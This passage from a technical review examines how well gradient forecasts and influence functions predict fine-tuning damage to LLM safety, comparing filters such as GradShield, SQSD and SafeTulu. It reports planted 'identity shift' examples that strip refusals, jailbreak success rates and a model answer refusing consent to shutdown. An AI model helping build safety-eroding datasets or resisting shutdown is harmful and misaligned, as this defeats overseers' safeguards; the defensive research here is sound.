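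Curvature is also harder to detect with paired changes. To second order, it adds the same amount to the safety change whether the weights move forward or backward. If that amount is similar for all the tested changes, it shifts every result equally and doesn't affect the correlation. Averaging the two results of each pair would reveal the shift, and the slope of realized against predicted changes would reveal errors of scale. Qi, Wang and colleagues report neither, so their test doesn't show how accurate the forecast is about the size of a safety change.

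A real training step can be longer or shorter than the tested changes, depending on the type of fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning, AdamW's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a length of about 0.04, twice ASCENT's working size. Agreement had already dropped sharply at that length. Many training runs start with a lower rate and raise it gradually, which makes the first steps shorter. The LoRA runs in the ASCENT experiments used a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. With the usual random initialization of A, their first step has a length of roughly 0.001, well below the smallest tested size.

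### Training loss on real optimizer steps

The most extensive data on ordinary steps come from *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026). The data cover the first 3,000 AdamW steps of 20 training runs with 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. Half the runs used supervised fine-tuning, and half used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the preferred answer in a pair over the rejected one. The runs trained between 1 and 16 of the model's 16 transformer blocks.

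To forecast the change in loss at each step, the researchers multiplied the loss gradient by the actual weight change. They measured error as the difference between the forecast and the actual change in loss, divided by the size of the forecast. The error was small in most settings. The exception was DPO with weights stored in 32-bit precision, where the error was larger and grew with the number of trained blocks, though it stayed below 1 and declined during training.

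An error below 1 guarantees that the forecast has the right sign, but not that it has the right size. With an error of 0.9, the loss could fall by a tenth of the predicted amount or by 1.9 times the predicted amount.

Half the study's runs stored the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. At low learning rates, rounding cancels most of the intended changes, and the share that remains grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate. Halving the rate therefore cuts the first-order effect on the loss to about a quarter instead of a half. A forecaster who used the optimizer's intended update would overestimate the effect of such a step, even with a perfect gradient. Chen, Villar and Hayou avoided this error by subtracting the stored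 weights before the step from those after it.

Training loss is the easiest quantity to forecast because the optimizer computes each step to reduce it, so the step is far from perpendicular to the loss gradient. A safety forecast is harder because it concerns prompts that weren't used to compute the step.

### Loss on other text

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, came closer to a safety forecast by measuring loss on prompts outside the training data. They trained models with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards or penalizes the model's own answers. They had the final model answer held-out prompts, then returned to earlier checkpoints and measured how much one gradient step on the training objective changed the endpoint loss, their term for the loss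 on those final answers.

The first-order forecast is the inner product of the endpoint-loss gradient and the training gradient. Across checkpoints, its squared correlation with the measured one-step change was close to 1 for both methods. Replacing the final model's answers with refusals to harmful prompts would turn the endpoint loss into the refusal proxy with its sign reversed, so the result is encouraging for forecasting how an update changes that proxy.

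Two features made the task easier, however. First, the training as a whole moves the model toward its final answers, so the steps tend to have a clear effect on the endpoint loss. A safety measure has no such built-in connection to the training objective. Second, Wang, Wang and colleagues defined the step as the learning rate times the plain gradient, which leaves out AdamW's momentum and rescaling. Ding and colleagues included Adam's rescaling in their near-perfect forecasts of validation loss, but their models were much smaller.

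In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied the loss on individual tokens during pretraining, the initial training on general text. They trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters, moved each saved checkpoint forward and backward along its next real update, and recorded the loss on tokens of held-out web text. Calculating a separate gradient for every token would have required too much computation, so they estimated each token's slope from a very short movement along the update and extended it in a straight line. This method tests whether the loss is nearly linear along the step, but it can't reveal errors in a calculated gradient.

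The linear forecast had a correlation close to 1 with the measured changes after the fast early phase of training, which took roughly 5,000 of 262,000 steps. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the later phase is more relevant. The loss fell on some tokens and rose on others, so the forecast was not simply predicting improvement everywhere.

A single training step raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, which makes the average change hard to forecast. In Mircea and colleagues' data on held-out text, these gains and losses canceled almost completely for most of training. Suppose 95% of the movement cancels, so that the average loss changes by only 5% of the typical change per token. If the forecast for every token is too high by that same 5%, it still correlates perfectly with the measured changes across tokens. But the forecast for the average is zero if the average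 loss fell, and twice the true change if it rose. A safety measure is an average over prompts, so its forecast can fail in the same way when an update makes some answers safer and others less safe.

### A single logit at increasing distances

A loss averages over many tokens, so it can obscure a change in the one token that determines whether the model refuses or complies. A logit, the raw score behind a token's probability, reflects that choice more directly. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) tested how far the weights can move before a forecast for a single logit fails.

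Researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to the weights of layer 10, then moved those weights a fixed distance η along the gradient. The predicted rise in the logit is η times the length of the gradient. They fitted a straight line to the measured and predicted rises across the 100 prompts. A perfect forecast would give a slope of 1 and an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of 1.

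| Distance moved | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The slope of realized rises against predicted ones shows whether the forecast gets their size right, which a correlation can't do. At a distance of 0.01, the R² is still 0.98, but the realized rises grow only 89% as fast as the predicted ones. At 0.1, the forecast is of little use for predicting either the size or the order of the rises.

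These distances do not carry over to other experiments. ASCENT's working size of 0.02 applies to each of 224 matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, so the weights as a whole move by about 0.3, three times the distance at which the logit forecast broke down. Yet ASCENT's forecasts of judged safety still correlated well with the outcome. Chang and colleagues changed only one layer, in the steepest direction for one logit, whereas ASCENT spreads the movement over the whole network. ASCENT's forecasts may also have been consistently too large or too small, which would not affect the correlations.

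Even an accurate logit forecast covers only one continuation of one prompt. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues compared the gradient for a fact with the gradient for the same answer after a negated prompt, such as "The capital of France is not". For learning the fact to make the false statement less likely, the two gradients should point in opposite directions. In Qwen3-4B, their average cosine similarity was 0.85, so a step that makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" usually also makes it more likely after the negated prompt. The average was 0.86 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. Forecasting how an update affects related prompts therefore requires including those prompts in the measure.

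### From a logit to a judged answer

How a change in a logit affects the answer depends on the starting logits. Suppose "I" (the start of a refusal) and "Sure" are the only plausible first tokens, and the logit of "I" is higher by 2. The probability of starting with "I" is then 88%, and an update that narrows the gap by 0.5 lowers it to 82%. If the model always picks the more probable token, it still starts with "I", but the same shift would change the first token on any prompt where "I" led by less than 0.5. Predicting how many refusals will disappear therefore requires the gap on every test prompt, even when the shift is known exactly.

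Later tokens add uncertainty. The log-probability of a 12-token refusal is the sum of 12 terms, so small errors in the same direction add up. Once the first token changes, a forecast for the original refusal no longer describes the answer the model is writing.

Averaging over many prompts smooths out some of these jumps, which helps explain why ASCENT's forecasts could track judged safety. The scores in that test were also relatively smooth. Llama Guard's probability can take any value from 0 to 1, and averaging GPT-4o's five-level ratings over 100 answers gives a fairly fine-grained score. The attack success rate is coarser because only a 4 or a 5 counts as a success. If one of the 100 answers moves from 3 to 4, the average safety score falls by 0.0025 and the attack success rate rises by one percentage point. A move from 1 to 3 lowers the safety score by twice as much but doesn't change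 the attack success rate. The ASCENT test used the average score, so its correlations may be higher than correlations with attack success would be.

The ASCENT test also excludes the updates that the four tasks themselves produced, but another experiment in the paper offers indirect evidence about them. Using the same two models and four tasks, Qi, Wang and colleagues measured how much ASCENT gains from dampening the components of task updates that are forecast to reduce safety. A single safety correction at the start lowered the attack success rate by an average of 13.4 points compared with plain fine-tuning. Adding the dampening increased the reduction to 20.2 points, and task performance was at least as good as with plain fine-tuning in all eight model-task combinations.

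The extra 6.8 points suggest that the forecast can identify harmful parts of ordinary updates. But they are the combined result of an 80-step run, and the experiment does not compare predicted and measured changes for any single step. It also lacks a control that dampens the same components regardless of sign, so some of the benefit could come simply from moving the weights less in directions that affect safety.

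## Scoring training examples by their predicted effect on safety

A first-order forecast can help someone decide whether to apply an update, and also which of several thousand examples to leave out of a dataset. To choose those examples, researchers have turned the forecast into a risk score for each one. They remove the examples with the highest scores, fine-tune on the rest and measure whether the model stays safer. The scores often rank examples well, but they give little indication of how much a dataset will damage the model's safety.

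### From a forecast to a score

Under plain gradient descent, the forecast is a sum of one contribution per example. Once the forecaster has chosen a proxy for safety, they can therefore score each example's risk by the inner product of its gradient with the proxy's gradient.

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple proxy for safety, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" as the first token of the answer to a harmful prompt. It scores each training example by how strongly its update would lower this difference. One prompt was almost enough, since its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from nine others. Scoring a dataset took about as long as one pass of fine-tuning.

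An earlier score, bi-directional anchoring, compares written answers instead of single tokens. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, start with a few harmful requests and pair each with two answers, one that complies and one that refuses. They average the loss gradients for the first kind of answer into g_harm and those for the second kind into g_safe. An example z with gradient g(z) then receives the score

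score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

The score is the first-order forecast for the refusal margin with the sign reversed and the learning rate left out. A high score means training on the example should make compliance more likely relative to refusal.

The method needed the safe reference. When He and colleagues scored Alpaca examples against the harmful answers alone, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 lowest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 3.8% when they used both references and 13.0% for 100 random examples. This is probably because complying and refusing answers have a lot in common, such as the request and ordinary English prose. Subtracting one inner product from the other removes the shared part.

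Other researchers have had less success with this score as a filter. In the DataShield experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples from sets of 10,000 and fine-tuned on the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark from 61.8% to 52.0% with Alpaca and from 80.5% to 71.5% with Dolly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on Alpaca, the rate fell only from 61.8% to 60.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the score misses signals later in the answer, because He and colleagues compute gradients from only the first ten tokens. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in this result because DataShield is a competing filter, but two other groups also got weak results from bi-directional anchoring.

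### What the score predicts about a whole run

A filter is useful only if removing an example changes the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run. Hu and colleagues define an example's true harmfulness as the model's average final safety after training without it, minus the average after training with it. They prove that for a small learning rate η and a run of n steps, this difference equals

η × (average score over the weights visited during training) + O(nη²)

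The first term is proportional to η, so the error relative to it grows with nη, which roughly measures how far the run can move the weights. In practice, Hu and colleagues compute the score only at the initial weights, so they also assume that it changes little during training. The proof requires the updates to vary smoothly with the weights, although the theorem assumes only that the updates are bounded.

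GradShield worked well in a test with planted examples. Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 "identity shift" examples, which damage safety without containing openly harmful text. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mixture raised its attack success rate from 0% to 75%. Filtering the data first reduced the rate to 53% with Llama Guard, 29% with OpenAI's moderation tool, and 1% with GradShield. But the planted examples formed a distinct group in otherwise ordinary data. Ranking the examples within Alpaca or Dolly is harder because the differences are smaller and no group stands out.

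### How SQSD scores an example

SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation) is a score for ranking ordinary data. It uses two reference models that Wang and colleagues train before scoring. They fine-tune one on unsafe answers and call the resulting change in weights the danger direction. They train the other to prefer safe answers and call that change the safety direction. Moving along the danger direction made all three tested models less safe. Moving along the safety direction made two of them safer, while the third, Llama-2-7B-Chat, was already very safe and improved only over a short distance.

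The calculation for one training example has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the LoRA matrices A and B, and take one step of plain gradient descent to get ΔA and ΔB.
2. Combine these into the effective change for each adapted weight matrix, ΔW ≈ BΔA + ΔBA.
3. Divide each ΔW by its length.
4. Take the inner product of the result with the danger direction for that matrix, and subtract the inner product with the safety direction. Both directions also have length 1.
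5. Add up the differences over all matrices.

Each inner product in step 4 is the cosine of an angle, so each matrix contributes between −2 and 2 to the score. Step 1 does not account for AdamW, the optimizer Wang and colleagues use in the actual fine-tuning.

The score depends heavily on the weights used to compute it, so the researchers look for weights where safety changes quickly along the chosen direction. For the safety direction, they use a point partway along it. For the danger direction, they use a late checkpoint from a pilot run on Alpaca or Dolly, because safety in these runs falls slowly at first and rapidly later. The Qwen3-8B checkpoint comes from step 5,850 of 6,250. The method therefore requires training two reference models and nearly finishing a similar fine-tuning run before scoring any examples.

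### Why short answers score too high

Without step 3, SQSD favors examples with very short answers. The fine-tuning loss is an average over the answer's tokens, so each token has more weight in a short answer. The first token is usually hard to predict because the answer's style is not yet clear, and the marker that ends a short answer is usually hard to predict because most answers in the training data are longer.

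Suppose these two tokens each have a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 1. A 4-token answer then has an average loss of 3.5, while a 200-token answer has an average of 1.05. A higher loss tends to produce a longer gradient, which has a larger inner product with any reference it points toward. In Dolly, Wang and colleagues found losses between 2 and 12 for answers of 4 to 9 tokens, and mostly between 1 and 4 for longer answers.

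Short answers were not especially dangerous, however. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the shortest answers gave an attack success rate of only 1.8%. Unnormalized SQSD still ranked short answers highest, and those in its top-scoring group averaged 12 tokens. Training on that group did less damage than training on either of the next two groups.

He et al. had noticed the same bias toward short answers and corrected for it by scaling each example's whole gradient to length 1. SQSD scales the change to each matrix separately, which also prevents a few matrices with large gradients from dominating the sum. Because both methods discard information about size, an example that the model already predicts almost perfectly can still receive a high score if its gradient points in the wrong direction, even though that gradient is tiny and would hardly change the model.

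### How well the scores track measured damage

To test SQSD, Wang and colleagues took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. They did this for three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the attack success rate fell with every step from the riskiest group to the safest. A random ranking would produce that order one time in 120. One of the two exceptions involved differences of less than a percentage point.

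The bi-directional gradient score ordered the groups correctly in only one of six combinations. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the group it ranked most dangerous gave an attack success rate of 3.5%, and the group it ranked safest gave 15.6%.

The count of 10 out of 12 somewhat overstates how well SQSD works. Wang and colleagues normally computed the danger part of the score at the most sensitive checkpoint, but they sometimes switched to another checkpoint when the scores failed to predict the damage consistently. Three of the 12 combinations use a lower-ranked checkpoint, and all three are among the ten successes. A company scoring new data could not make this correction, because it would not yet know the outcome.

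Much of the difference between the riskiest and safest groups is also visible in the text of the examples. A reward model, which rates each example's safety by reading it, produced an average gap of 43.8 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 49.9 for SQSD. The reward model was much worse at ordering the groups in between, and got the full order right in only one of six combinations.

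Wang and colleagues also used scores from one model to divide the data for another. The table shows the attack success rates after training on groups of Dolly examples, with LoRA except where noted.

| Model that supplied the scores | Model fine-tuned | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
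| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 55.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.6% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

The order carried over to every model, apart from one tie. But the last two rows show that scores from another model were worse at finding safe data. The riskiest group by Qwen's scores was just as damaging to Llama as the riskiest group by Llama's own scores. The safest group by Qwen's scores, however, gave an attack success rate of 28.0%, compared with 4.7% for the safest group by Llama's own scores. This matters for a filter because the model trains on the examples that remain.

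### Scoring almost a million examples

Scoring a large dataset with full gradients takes a lot of compute. Reddy and colleagues developed a method that needs less, SimpleLoRIF, and applied it to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. SimpleLoRIF simplifies a method from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) that compresses each gradient before comparing it with others.

LoRIF compresses each example's gradient without building it in full. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum over the tokens in the example. Each term is the outer product of two vectors, the activations that enter the matrix and the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. (An outer product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other.) LoRIF first multiplies each vector by a fixed random matrix that reduces it to 32 numbers, so the sum is a 32 by 32 matrix.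 Random projections of this kind preserve inner products on average.

A further approximation replaces the 32 by 32 matrix with the outer product of two vectors, u and v, which reduces the storage for each weight matrix from 1,024 numbers to 64. The similarity of two examples at a given weight matrix is then (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂), and their overall similarity is the sum of these products over all the chosen matrices.

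SimpleLoRIF omits LoRIF's inverse-Hessian weighting, which corrects for curvature, and computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks. Backpropagation starts at the output, so it can stop after those four blocks. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks based on a test that used gradient similarity to the training data to predict which mathematics test problems a model would newly solve after training. Using four blocks gave a modest AUC of 0.684 and made the calculation 91.5% faster than using the whole network. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65, and using six or eight improved little on four. The test did not involve safety.

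Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients for Tulu 3 with Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 graphics processors. They scored each example by its similarity to the closest cluster of gradients from 43,469 unsafe answers in the SafeRLHF dataset. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and called the rest SafeTulu.

### What filtering did to the retrained models

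Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu, using the full dataset and three filtered versions. Each filtered version left out 20% of the examples. One left out examples at random, one left out those that a Qwen 3 8B judge rated least safe, and one used bi-directional anchoring to choose which to leave out. The researchers then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The table shows average attack success rates over three training runs.

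| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | Judge | Bi-directional anchoring | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The "up to 22%" reduction reported in the abstract is relative to the rate after training on the full dataset, and for Qwen it means a fall of 10.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger relative reduction, about 40%, but this was only 4.7 points, and random removal alone accounted for 2 of them. The benefit was also smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that works toward a harmful request over several turns. SafeTulu lowered the attack's success rate by 3 to 7 points. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following mostly stayed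 close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

Removing 20% of the data happens to favor the gradient filter over the judge. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, the judge worked best at 10% removal, with an attack success rate of 35.0%. The gradient filter's rate at that setting was 33.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. At 20% removal, the gradient filter's rate fell to 30.3%, while the judge's rose to 39.0%. At 40% removal, the gradient filter's rate rose to 39.0%, slightly above the 38.0% for the full dataset.

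The reversal may occur because a larger cut removes examples that teach the model to refuse. SafeTulu's score uses only a harmful reference and lacks the safe reference that He and colleagues found essential. A refusal and a harmful answer can respond to the same request, so their gradients may be similar. Reddy and colleagues removed 39% of the WildJailbreak subset and 41% of WildGuardMix, both of which contain many refusals. One removed example they print is a brief refusal of a request about illegal pornography. They did not test SimpleLoRIF with a safe reference, so it is unclear whether adding one would help.

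### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

SafeTulu shows that gradients from an ordinary model can help filter a general dataset. Emergent misalignment is a harder test, because the training examples contain only flawed code while the damage appears in answers about other subjects. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 6,000 examples each of insecure and matched secure code, and harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned. The AUCs were close to chance before fine-tuning on insecure code (0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral) and rose to 0.604 and 0.865 afterward.

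Only the "before" figures are relevant to forecasting, and even they use harmful answers that the fine-tuned models wrote, although a forecaster could use answers from another source. The Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, and four smaller Qwen models, also before fine-tuning on insecure code, had AUCs between 0.507 and 0.590. The 0.865 for Mistral shows that gradients can connect the insecure code to the harmful answers after the damage has occurred, which helps in tracing its cause.

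The choice of harmful answers can also reverse the result. When Reddy and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Qwen model harmful answers written by the fine-tuned Mistral model, the AUC dropped from 0.604 to 0.247. A filter that used those answers as its reference would mostly have removed the secure code. Giving Qwen's answers to Mistral made little difference, with an AUC of 0.832.

GradShield depends on the state of the scoring model in the opposite way. Hu and colleagues computed its scores with checkpoints from two fine-tuning runs, then trained fresh models on the filtered data. The filter kept working with checkpoints that had seen only benign data, but it failed with those from a run that included harmful examples, and the fresh models became harmful. GradShield's planted examples teach the model to comply directly, so they produce a clear gradient in a well-behaved model but teach little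 to one that has already learned to comply. With insecure code, the connection to broader misbehavior seems to form during training, so it barely shows in the original model's gradients.

### Why a good ranking does not predict the size of the damage

Reddy and colleagues' filter removes a fixed share of the examples, so only their ranking by score matters. Multiplying every score by ten, or adding the same number to each, would leave the same examples at the top.

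SQSD's score doesn't reflect the learning rate, although the damage depends on it. Dividing each weight change by its length cancels the learning rate out. The riskiest group of Dolly examples gave Qwen3-8B an attack success rate of 71.3% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but only 13.9% at 10⁻⁵. Full fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave 10.7% for the riskiest group chosen by the same method. SQSD ranked the five groups correctly in all three settings, but nobody could have told from the scores alone whether to expect a serious problem or a mild one.

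A low score does not mean that an example is safe. Guo and colleagues selected Alpaca and Dolly examples by how strongly their gradients conflict with safety. Avoiding high-conflict examples reduced the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2% in one setting. But training on even the 100 examples with the least conflict gave rates above 52% in every setting they tested. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, while general drift during fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals. A ranking only compares examples within a dataset, so it always produces a "safest" group, even when training on that group would do serious damage.

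To forecast the size of the safety change from these scores, a forecaster would have to measure how much safety changes per unit of score for a particular model, optimizer and learning rate. The forecaster would also have to know how the examples' effects combine. Adding up the scores ignores AdamW's shared scaling and how gradients change during training.

In GradShield, Hu and colleagues manage without that information by first fine-tuning on the full dataset and testing the result. If the model is unsafe, they fit one or two bell curves to the distribution of scores, choose a cut-off, remove the examples above it and fine-tune again. If the new model fails the safety test, they lower the cut-off and repeat. When 30% of the examples were harmful, one round reduced the attack success rate to 2%. At 50%, the rate was 26% after the first round and 1% after the second. At 90%, the model still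 complied with 95% of harmful requests after the first round and 25% after the second.

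## Influence functions and the effect of data on a trained model

The scores in the previous section use gradients at one set of weights. Influence functions estimate how the model at the end of training would differ if one example had been given slightly more or less weight in training. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. The classical formula assumes that training has converged, which is rarely true of a fine-tuned language model. Researchers still disagree about how informative the formula is when training has not converged.

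### The formula for a converged model

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimize it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ*) = 0. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The minimum moves to θ* + Δθ, where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

∇J(θ* + Δθ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δθ) = 0

For a small Δθ, the first term is approximately ∇J(θ*) + HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. ∇J(θ*) drops out because training has converged. In the second term, θ* can stand in for θ* + Δθ, since the difference is only of order ε². This leaves HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore

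Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying by the safety gradient gives the predicted change in safety:

S(θ* + Δθ) − S(θ*) ≈ −ε∇S(θ*)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Setting ε to 1/n adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/n removes it. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the loss on the other examples rises as the weights move. If the weights can move in some direction without raising that loss, a single example can shift them a long way.

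Koh and Liang assumed that J is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights meets this condition, and the formula works well for it. They trained such a model to recognize handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 examples with the largest predicted influence on one test image, removing one at a time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

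### One step and the final model

The first-order forecast of the change in S from a plain gradient step on example z is −η∇S·∇L(z). The influence function puts H⁻¹ between the two gradients and replaces the learning rate with the example's extra weight. It estimates the change in S once training with that extra weight has converged, rather than after a single step.

A model with a single weight shows how much the effect of one training step on an example can differ from the effect of adding a copy of that example to the dataset. Suppose the model has converged on 100 examples. The loss on one of them has a gradient of 2, safety rises by 3 per unit increase in the weight, and the learning rate is 0.01. A step on that example alone moves the weight by −0.02 and changes safety by −0.06. The effect of adding a second copy to the dataset instead depends on the curvature h of the average loss.

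| Curvature h | One step on the example alone | Second copy, after 25 more steps on all the data | Second copy, at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.015 | −0.6 |
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.0056 | −0.006 |

The final effect is ten times the single-step effect when curvature is low (h = 0.1) and a tenth of it when curvature is high (h = 10). The third column shows that 25 steps of gradient descent on the full dataset produce 93% of the final effect when h is 10, but only about 2.5% when h is 0.1. In a short fine-tuning run that stops before convergence, the influence function would therefore greatly overstate the effects that take longest to develop.

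The first-order forecast and the influence function agree on the sign when the model has one weight and positive curvature, but they may disagree when it has more weights. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, −2), the example's gradient is (1, 1), and the curvatures are 0.1 and 10. The first-order forecast for a step of size η is a safety gain of η. The influence function predicts a change of −9.8ε, a loss, when the example is upweighted by ε, because dividing by the curvature moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second.

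The formula also uses gradients at the final weights, which do not exist before training. A forecaster can compute the same expression at the original model's weights, but the derivation does not justify the result because those weights do not minimize the fine-tuning loss.

### Damping and EK-FAC

A language model rarely reaches a minimum of its fine-tuning loss. Away from a minimum, the Hessian H can have zero curvature in some directions, so it has no inverse, or negative curvature, which reverses the sign of the predicted effect. To avoid both problems, researchers usually first replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For a language model's usual loss, G equals the Fisher matrix and never has negative curvature. They then add a constant λ, the damping, to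 the curvature in every direction.

In the one-weight example, a damping of 1 changes the predicted effects at convergence from −0.6 and −0.006 to about −0.055 and −0.0055. Damping mainly limits movement along flat directions. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, (G + λI)⁻¹ is almost 1/λ times the identity matrix, and the formula becomes the first-order forecast for a gradient step with learning rate ε/λ. The amount of damping therefore determines how much the result differs from a plain gradient score.

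Even with these changes, the matrix is far too large to store. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, G has about 280 trillion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works as follows:

1. Treat each layer separately and ignore curvature that links different layers.
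2. For each weight matrix, collect the activations a that enter it and the gradients s at its output, using outputs sampled from the model. Average aaᵀ and ssᵀ to get two small matrices, each about 4,096 by 4,096 in this example. Together they approximate the curvature, on the assumption that a and s vary independently.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both small matrices. Each pair, one from either matrix, defines a direction in weight space, which gives about 16.8 million directions.
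4. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction. These measurements replace the less accurate values implied by step 2.
5. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, express it in these directions, divide each entry by the measured value plus λ, and convert the result back.

A forecaster can apply step 5 once to the safety gradient, then take the inner product of the result with each training example's gradient. Older iterative methods could need thousands of passes, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient. Using EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues were able to study models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the previous record was 300 million. They studied only pretrained models, and covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in a transformer.

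One query in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" was a chat assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages shared its theme, and the top one was a science-fiction scene about a lonely computer whose crew is leaving. Such results can suggest where a behavior came from, but they don't test whether removing the passages would change it.

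### What the formula computes without convergence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, says the original influence function performs poorly in practice. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch between the formula's estimates and the results of actual retraining to five sources.

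Influence function estimates can differ from the results of actual retraining for five reasons, and three of them account for most of the difference. First, retraining usually starts from new random weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones, and training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights. Second, damping keeps the weights near their old values, a constraint that retraining doesn't have. Third, if the original run stopped early, continuing without an example changes the model partly because it trains for longer. The other two sources of error, the linear approximation and the approximate matrix inverse, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks tested.

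Bae and colleagues then asked what problem the damped formula does solve. Let θₛ be the weights at which training stopped. The formula closely approximates the weights θ that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its output at θₛ. The solution, called the proximal Bregman response function, describes an edit to the finished model that fits one example slightly better or worse while changing the other outputs and the weights as little as possible. When ε = 0, θₛ minimizes this expression even if training never converged, so the earlier derivation still works, with G + λI in place of H. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as giving the exact influence for a different object.

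The proximal response is less useful for a safety forecast because fine-tuning moves the outputs on the whole dataset at once, with no penalty for departing from the old ones. Grosse and colleagues checked their calculations against the proximal response, but they explicitly left open how well it reflects training. For example, they expected it to miss large reorganizations inside a model.

### Li and colleagues' negative results

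Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether influence scores could identify harmful examples in a fine-tuning set. They mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones from Alpaca, fine-tuned with LoRA, and used the scores to pick the training example that had most influenced a harmful answer. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama-2-7B-Chat was harmful.

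| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, no Hessian | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
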